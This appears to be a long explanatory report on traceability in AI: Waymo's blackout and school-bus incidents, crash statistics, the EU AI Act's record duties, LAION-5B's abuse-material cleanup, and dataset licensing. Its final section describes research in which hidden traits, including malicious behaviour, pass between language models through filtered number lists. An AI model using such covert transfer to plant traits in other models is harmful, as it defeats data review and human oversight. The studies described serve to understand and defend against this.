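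The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period came after Waymo had suspended its service. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city thinks its figures are too low because staff were busy with the emergency and made few records about cars.

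Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge", which is only partly true. It had anticipated dark traffic lights, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts, but it had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. There had also been warnings. City officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars blocking traffic before Waymo's commercial approval in August 2023, as Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* recalls. In June 2025 dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo. Waymo had therefore specified what one car should do at a dark light, but not properly what should happen when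 hundreds of cars needed help at once.

The published figures do not fully explain the backlog. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If the number was similar in December and every one of the 7,000 crossings needed a confirmation, agents would have received about 20 requests a minute over the six hours before the suspension, or one per agent every three and a half minutes. Agents usually answer within seconds, so they should have kept up easily. Perhaps the requests came in a short burst, took much longer than usual, or went to only a few agents, since each agent handles only the types of request they are certified for. Waymo could tell which from its request log. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised for the disruption but declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or to say how long its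 cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo therefore needs evidence that the cars cross safely without that check.

### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the cause. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software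 predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a stationary Waymo was blocking the school bus, and the older feature then moved the car forward.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known failure, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
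| October | Engineers notice a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | An internal safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB announces its own investigation |
| 9 November | NHTSA starts to examine whether the recall was adequate |

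Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It updated the last car eight weeks after the first known failure, which is quick for a recall. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January, some of them after the fix.

The January case had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

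Waymo and six other companies had assured a US senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites the January case as a reason to doubt this. The assurance is more plausible when the car's sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the path an agent suggests. But the software queried an agent about the bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

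NHTSA's latest inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), so its findings are due in early 2027.

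### From an event to a corrected release

Investigators can separate the two causes only if they can reconstruct what the car detected, what the software did with it and what the human answered. The table applies this to the January case.

| Record | What it has to show | Published about 12 January |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor log | What the car's sensors detected | The bus's own cameras recorded flashing lights and two extended stop arms |
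| Decision log | How the software classified the bus and why the car moved | The car stopped, sent a question and moved after the answer |
| Software version | The exact release in the car | Waymo's fifth-generation system, two months after the fix |
| Remote-assistance record | The question, the images the agent saw, the answer and the time | The question, the answer and the agent's location |
| Incident report | Who reported the event, and to whom | The school district reported it |
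| Change record | The cause, the correction, the tests and the approval | Nothing specific to this case |

Waymo probably has most of the missing information. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a car and regularly audits the logs. After a crash, a specialist team collects photographs, police reports and sensor logs. But neither the bus violations nor the delayed ambulance involved a crash. Waymo also needs to review logs when a car breaks a traffic law or blocks a road, and to get reports from outsiders such as schools and dispatchers.

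Once engineers have the logs, they can recreate the event in simulation. A useful test should fail on the old release and pass on the corrected one. The simulation also has to account for the drivers behind the car, who may behave differently than in the recording if the corrected car stays still. The engineers then need to rerun the rest of the tests, since the August fault came from a change to a different part of the software. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the fix without describing it, and does not explain why the tests of the August release missed the fault. Engineers should test every release to check that the car stays stopped until the stop arm retracts, whichever part of the software has changed.

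Trying a release on a few cars first would probably not have caught this fault. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, they met about 16,000 in the eight weeks before the fix was complete, and the 12 citations amount to about one per 1,300 encounters. A trial on 5% of the fleet would meet 100 buses a week and need about 40 weeks for a 95% chance of at least one such failure. Violations probably outnumbered citations, which would shorten the wait, but simulating thousands of bus stops would still be much faster.

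### How many miles without a death

The same arithmetic limits what a fleet's mileage can show about its death rate. If the true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−pn). This chance is 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If no one dies, the distance is 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A single death raises the upper bound on the fleet's rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

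In 2016 those distances looked out of reach for test fleets. In February 2026 Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months, and by the end of June they had driven 271.3 million in total. That total does not settle the question, because Waymo's safety data combine deaths with serious injuries, and the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The US average also includes freeways and country roads. If human drivers cause fewer deaths per mile on the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, Waymo needs even more miles to show that its cars cause fewer still.

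### What an update does to the count

The formula assumes that the system stays the same for all n miles, so strictly, every software update restarts the count. A release that stays in service for eight weeks at 4 million miles a week covers 32 million miles, far short of 275 million. With no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the US average.

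Some of the earlier miles should still count after a new release, because most of the software and all of the sensors may be unchanged. They should not all count, because a release can introduce a new fault, as the August release did, and miles driven before the fault existed could not have revealed it. How much of the old record counts depends on the evidence that the new release is no worse, which comes from tracing what the change affects and repeating the tests. Waymo's total goes back to 2019 and covers many releases, so it is better evidence about Waymo's process for producing safe releases than about the release now on the road. That evidence is still valuable, provided the process has not deteriorated.

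### Waymo's crash record

The record is strong for outcomes less severe than death. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
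| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. For the injury row, it also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

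The first row works out to three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, a gap that chance alone can't plausibly explain. The evidence for a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, based on zero crashes in 8.6 million miles. By the rule above, the true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22.

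A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, gives some independent support for Waymo's safety claims. It covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, although the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) notes that the study agrees with Waymo's newer figures but does not verify them. It adds that the areas covered have almost no snow and that Waymo can't fully match the time of day when comparing its cars with human drivers.

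Critics also object that the human benchmark includes old cars, so part of the difference may come from modern automatic braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports this argument along with one from Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that overall figures can play down unusual failures. The age of the cars matters when judging whether the software drives better than a person would in the same car, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who benefits either way. Koopman's objection is harder to answer because crash counts leave out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone or holds up an ambulance.

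### The safety case and an outside audit

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and treats its crash record as a later check. Favarò and colleagues at the company described the safety case method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). They sort hazards into three layers: the vehicle and its computing platform, its driving behaviour, and the operation of the service. They expect the case to change as they gather evidence from the road, and they ask reviewers to assess how credible its arguments and evidence are.

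Both episodes fit this scheme. The August fault falls under driving behaviour, and the overloaded agents and hotline fall under the operation of the service. Waymo's method therefore had a category that covered the blackout. But outsiders would need the completed case, as well as the published method, to see what Waymo had assumed about the number of simultaneous requests.

The testing company TÜV SÜD audited the remote-assistance programme in 2025. Its auditors spent several days at one site, examined training and daily practice, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide to best practice. Waymo also cites the audit as evidence that people follow its internal safety processes. The audit provides evidence about process from outside the company, but as described, it did not cover whether there are enough agents for a citywide emergency. An audit of training also cannot rule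 out that a remote agent will give a wrong answer about a particular bus.

### One event, many cars

The best argument for relying on the average is that it already includes surprises. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars must have met thousands of situations that no engineer had listed, and they still had far fewer serious crashes than people do. Human drivers also fail in unexpected situations, and they added to the gridlock during the blackout. The evidence favours an average Waymo over an average driver on an ordinary day.

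But human drivers mostly make their own separate mistakes, while Waymo's cars share software, remote agents and a hotline. Over its whole history, Waymo has had 55 fewer serious crashes than would be expected of human drivers. A single event that caused 55 serious crashes would cancel that advantage, and in a fleet of about 4,000 cars, it would need to involve only one car in 73. Nothing Waymo has reported comes close to this, and such an event may be very unlikely. The mileage can't show how unlikely, though, because all the miles driven during one blackout amount to one test of how the fleet handles a blackout. Even if the fleet had come through ten independent citywide emergencies without a death, the chance of a death in the next one could still be as high as 26%.

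Stopping is usually the safe choice when one car can't handle a situation, but it can be a problem when many cars do it together. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman told Mexico Business News. In an earthquake, the phone network might fail too. Waymo says that a car that loses contact with its agents can find a safe place to pull over, but hundreds of cars might then be trying to pull over on the same streets that fire engines need.

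Koopman has argued that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that companies test with city agencies, on the road where necessary, and revise as their fleets grow. The city also wants the location and duration of each stop. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and later released the total without locations or durations. The city's request is reasonable because an exercise that cut a few hundred cars off from their agents would reveal more about how the fleet would handle an earthquake than another 50 million miles of ordinary driving.

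## The EU AI Act: traceability as a legal duty

San Francisco had to press Waymo for records that the company at first withheld as a trade secret. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires many such records for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and authorities can demand to see them. The Act became law in August 2024, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with those changes marked.

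An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, has fewer duties.

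A provider may decide that a listed tool is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must then document that decision and register the system. The exception never covers software that profiles people, and a tool that ranks job applicants almost certainly profiles them.

### What has to be recorded, and for how long

| Stage | Who | What the record contains | Minimum time |
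|---|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Provider | Origin of the data, labelling and cleaning, assumptions, checks for bias, known gaps | 10 years, within the technical documentation |
| Technical documentation (11, 18, Annex IV) | Provider | Design, training, tests, planned changes | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Automatic logs (12, 19) | Provider | Events during use | 6 months, for logs it controls |
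| Human oversight (14) | Provider | How people can interpret, override and stop the system | 10 years, within the technical documentation |
| Quality management (17, 18) | Provider | Written procedures and the responsibilities of managers and staff | 10 years |
| Use (26) | Deployer | Logs it controls | 6 months |
| Monitoring after sale (72) | Provider | A plan, and data on performance in use | 10 years for the plan |
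| Serious incidents (73) | Provider | A report to the authority | Not stated |

Article 10 requires datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements are close to the four properties that SMIRK's developers used. To look for bias, a provider may exceptionally process sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, but it must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deleting the data protects applicants, but a later auditor can then read the result of the check but cannot repeat it.

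The technical documentation has to exist before the system goes on sale. Annex IV of the original *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires it to include where the training data came from, how people labelled the data, and test reports dated and signed by those responsible. The ten-year rule applies to documents and does not mention the datasets or the weights, although the provider needs a written procedure for retaining data. An authority might therefore be able to read how a provider trained a model but have nothing to rebuild it from, whereas Xwing's record would have let an authority do more than read about the training.

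The rules on logs are vaguer. Article 12 specifies minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, such as hiring tools, the provider must work out which events need to be logged.

Human oversight may leave almost no trace. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. The deployer must assign people with the competence, training and authority to do this. But outside remote identification, neither has to record who reviewed which result. The case of Uber's test operator shows that a duty to supervise achieves little if nobody can tell whether supervision took place.

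Article 17 brings the other duties into one quality management system. It lists 13 aspects the system must cover, including data management, testing, incident reporting and an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for each aspect. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, but a provider that builds a hiring tool on one needs a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the necessary information and access.

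An employer must tell workers and applicants that it uses a high-risk system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority. A public employer must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, but an ordinary private firm does not have to.

Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring can count. The 2024 text gives the provider at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also tell the authority before changing the system in a way that might affect the search for the cause.

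### A rejected applicant

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The company trained version 3.2 on 60,000 past applications to twelve employers and released it in January 2028. Each application in the training data was labelled with whether the applicant got an interview. A logistics firm uses the software to shortlist planners, with a cut-off of 60. An applicant who spent two years caring for a child scores 41, and the firm rejects her on 10 March. She suspects that her career gap counted against her.

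| Question | Record that answers it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did software play a part? | The notice to applicants | Employer |
| Which version scored her, and on what input? | The automatic log, if the provider designed it to include this | Employer or provider |
| What did version 3.2 learn from? | The description of the data in the technical documentation | Provider |
| Did anyone test how it treats people with career gaps? | The bias checks and signed test reports | Provider |
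| Could the recruiter overrule the score? | The instructions for use | Both |
| Did the recruiter read her application? | None that the Act requires | |
| Who was responsible for the release? | The accountability framework | Provider |
| Have other applicants had the same problem? | The monitoring data | Provider |

She can't see most of these records herself. Under the 2024 text, she has the right to have the employer clearly explain the system's role in the decision, and to complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority can then demand the documentation and logs.

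Suppose the test report covers 2,000 well-qualified applicants, of whom the tool shortlisted 600, or 30%. The provider compared men with women and older applicants with younger ones, and found little difference. The authority asks about the 100 applicants with a career gap of more than a year. The tool shortlisted 12 of them. If it treated them like everyone else, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The problem would barely affect the overall accuracy figure, because these applicants make up only 5% of the test.

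The documentation also suggests a cause. The labels record which applicants recruiters chose to interview, so the model could have learned the recruiters' prejudice against career gaps. As with the missed aircraft, the provider would have to retrain the model and test it again to confirm this. The provider could then use the logs to find the other applicants version 3.2 had scored, so that employers could reconsider them.

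Much of this depends on how soon she complains. If she waits until 20 October, more than six months will have passed, and the employer or provider may lawfully have deleted the log. The authority could still find out how the provider built version 3.2, but perhaps not what score it gave her.

### Who checks the system before sale

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

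| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring tools and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if such standards are missing or the provider applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Products such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
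| Aircraft, cars and trains (Annex I, Section B) | The sector's authorities, under their own rules |

The provider of the hiring tool therefore examines its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The Act does not require whoever does this to be independent of the developers, whereas aviation requires such independence for many checks on its more critical software. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools if notified bodies have the capacity.

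A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the logistics firm retrained the tool on its own past hires and the change was substantial, the firm would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Changes planned at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This works like the FDA's change control plan, except that the maker of a hiring tool approves its own plan.

Providers can make their task easier by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requests, reviews and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If they do, authorities and courts presume that the system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, but no others, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. This is called presumption of conformity. Providers may use other methods, but must then show that these are good enough.

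### Aircraft, cars and machinery

Aircraft and cars already need approval from specialised authorities, and a second approval under the AI Act would duplicate much of that work. The Act therefore puts them in Section B of Annex I, where only a few of its articles apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, states that the sector laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is a step towards this for aviation.

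The arrangement makes sense for PilotEye, since EASA is better placed than a general AI authority to judge a traffic detector. Its weakness is that "in due course" sets no deadline. Until each sector updates its rules, a maker of driverless trains or cars has no direct duty under the AI Act to keep the records that a hiring-tool provider will have to keep.

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another law firm, Loyens & Loeff, explains that machinery with AI components now has to meet only its own sector's safety rules, which must give equivalent protection. Medical devices stay in Section A, so a retinal scanner like IDx-DR would have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act, with a single set of documentation. The Commission can remove overlapping duties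 where the product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The leak-detecting network in the valve example would still be a safety component, because its purpose is to shut the valve. A network that schedules the pump to save electricity would not be one, as long as a bad schedule could not hurt anybody. The provider decides what the intended purpose is, so without the exception for dangerous failures, it could describe a hazardous system as a convenience.

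### New dates and late standards

The rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The reasons given in the Omnibus are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. The Commission had wanted the rules to start earlier if standards and guidance were ready, and on these dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates for predictability, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are finished.

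Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt until someone substantially modifies them. Orrick notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could lead a provider to release a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements that might bring it under the Act.

The standards were first due in April 2025, and the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. To speed up the work, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if the public enquiry, the main round of comments, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version.

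| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (previously the draft prEN 18286) | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
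| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |

EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the logging standard appears on time and takes as long to be cited, providers will have about three months to use it before their duties begin.

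EN 18286 may also give providers less legal protection than they expect. Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but the quality management duty is in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC still present the standard as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 17 in particular.

The draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would make Article 12 more precise. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to occur, which would cover a detector that misses an aircraft. The provider would have to choose a level of traceability based on the hazards it has identified. For logs, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's operation to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is useful but limited, because a log could establish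 both facts about version 3.2 without explaining why the applicant scored 41.

### Paperwork and performance

People accuse the Act of rewarding paperwork, and the criticism is understandable. The hiring-tool provider could have every required document and still have a biased product, and nobody outside the company would have to examine the documents or the product before the tool went on sale.

The lack of performance thresholds makes this worse. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but neither gives a number. In the example, the tool shortlisted people with career gaps at 40% of the overall rate. It would fail if the provider had set a minimum of 80% in advance and pass if the minimum had been 35%, and the records could be equally complete in both cases.

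So far the standards have done little to fix this. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomes EN 18286 because it turns legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified. That description is fair, but its focus on processes also shows the limit of a quality management standard. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, goes further by giving objective criteria for judging whether a security measure is adequate.

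There are good reasons not to put one accuracy figure in a standard for every sector. The IDx-DR trial could have a minimum sensitivity because expert readers could establish which patients had the disease. In hiring, nobody can establish how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because they never get to do it. But we can still measure how often a tool shortlists applicants from different groups. Even without setting a limit on the differences, a standard for hiring tools could prescribe how to measure them and require the provider to publish and justify its own limit. I think the Act is weaker without such a standard.

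The best defence of the paperwork is that it makes it possible to hold firms liable and correct their mistakes. Without records, the applicant could prove only that the firm had rejected her. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, and a test report or log can supply those facts. A missing record also helps her case, because failing to check for bias will itself be a breach that is easier to prove than discrimination. A provider that knows which version scored each applicant can also correct other decisions besides hers.

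This defence is convincing about what happens after somebody complains, but less so about prevention, since most rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected and self-assessment gives no outsider a reason to look earlier. It also depends on the log still existing. The draft logging standard would help because, if harm is irreversible, it requires providers to keep logs until that harm can be identified and attributed. Whether losing a job opportunity counts as irreversible is debatable. In its criteria for adding new high-risk uses, the Act describes harm to fundamental rights as not easily reversible, which favours keeping the applicant's log for longer than six months.

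## General-purpose models: untraced training data and outside review of safety claims

The hiring-tool company could list all 60,000 applications it had trained on. Developers of general-purpose models, which can write, program or draw for almost any user, train them on billions of items copied from the web, most of which nobody has looked at. One of the few collections open to outside inspection was LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022 for research, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 because a Stanford researcher had found links to child sexual abuse material in it.

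### LAION-5B and its copies

LAION filtered the data before release, but the filters missed some child sexual abuse material. LAION's leaders knew this could happen and had discussed it on their public chat server, according to 404 Media. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known illegal material, so that nobody had to view it. LAION (2024) then repeated the search with longer lists from two child-protection organisations and reissued the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B.

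| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Entries in the original dataset | about 5.85 billion |
| Working links to known or likely illegal images, found by Thiel | 1,008 |
| Fingerprints supplied by the two organisations | 16.2 million |
| Links LAION removed after matching, including Thiel's | 2,236 |
| Entries in the reissued dataset | about 5.53 billion |

The 2,236 links amount to about one in 2.6 million. An inspector looking at random images would need to see nearly 8 million for a 95% chance of finding one, and viewing the material would be a crime in many countries. Matching fingerprints was the only practical method, and LAION could use it because it had hashed the images in early 2023 to stop people from swapping the pictures behind the links.

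LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to material its partners knew about in July 2024. That seems too confident, because LAION matched exact hashes and would have missed copies that someone had cropped or saved again. But many of the links were probably dead by then, so the number that still led to illegal images may have been much lower.

Finding everyone who had used LAION-5B was harder than cleaning it. Xwing stored every image it used for its aircraft detector, but LAION-5B contains only web addresses. Each user had to download the images, and an address may lead to a different image a year later, or to nothing. Two companies that trained on LAION-5B could therefore have used different images, and an auditor cannot tell which ones from the dataset's name alone. LAION deleted the copies it controlled but could only urge everyone else to do the same. Stanford Internet Observatory's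 *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* attributes the difficulty of cleaning or recalling such datasets to the lack of a central host.

LAION found a way for people to clean old copies of the dataset without learning which links were illegal. Along with those links, it removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones that its software rated as probably unsafe. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete whatever is missing. A published list of the illegal links would have been a directory of illegal material.

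Deleting an entry from a dataset does not change the weights of models that developers have already trained on it. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire such models and stop distributing them where feasible. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face about eight months after the discovery. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded or the many models they had built by training it further. Fortune (2023) reported a call for other platforms to stop offering the older versions, which was probably the most anyone could ask without a record of who had them.

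### Missing and wrong licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their original sources. *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) reports that popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

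These mistakes build up through copying. One person combines thirty datasets into a collection, another converts it to a new format, and a third uploads it under whichever licence seems to fit. A wrong licence can do more damage than a missing one, because a careful developer will investigate a blank field but may trust a completed one. The group cut the share of datasets without a licence to about 30% by going back to the sources, so much of the missing information existed but had been lost in copying.

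A few developers release their models with the training text, code and intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo language models. The institute's tool OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues described in 2025, takes a model's answer and finds long passages in it that appear word for word in the training data. It searches several trillion words and word fragments in a few seconds. A match shows that the text was in the training data but doesn't prove that it caused the answer, and a paraphrased source produces no match. Outsiders can't do a comparable search for the leading commercial models, because their makers don't disclose what the training data contain.

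### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Even complete access to the data would not be enough if reviewers could not recognise harmful content by reading it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a preference can pass from one language model to another through lists of numbers. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

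In another version, the teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, which the original model never did.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, and so from the same weights. A simplified example helps explain why. Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on a number prompt rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Training the teacher to favour owls has raised its first weight by 0.2, so its output on that prompt is 0.1 higher than the student's. If the student takes one training step to close the gap, each weight moves by the gap multiplied by that weight's influence on the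 output, so the first rises by 0.05 and the second by 0.1. The student's first weight has moved towards the teacher's, although the prompt had nothing to do with owls.

More generally, if the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d, and J describes how each weight affects the output, a small training step moves the student by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and d is η|Jd|², which can't be negative. A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the training data are about. In a model that started from different weights, the first weight may have nothing to do with owls, so training on the teacher's numbers need not pass on its preference for them.

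Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is much more fragile than it first seemed. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. For a weight matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to adjust instead of 16 million. When Nief and colleagues used LoRA to pass a preference for wolves from a teacher model to a student, the student's answers mentioned wolves 21% of the time at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, against 9% before training. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

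The system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question, mattered even more. These results are for student models that Nief and colleagues trained at rank 8 with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT.

| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| The same ChatGPT prompt | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| A prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, its real name | 0.9% |

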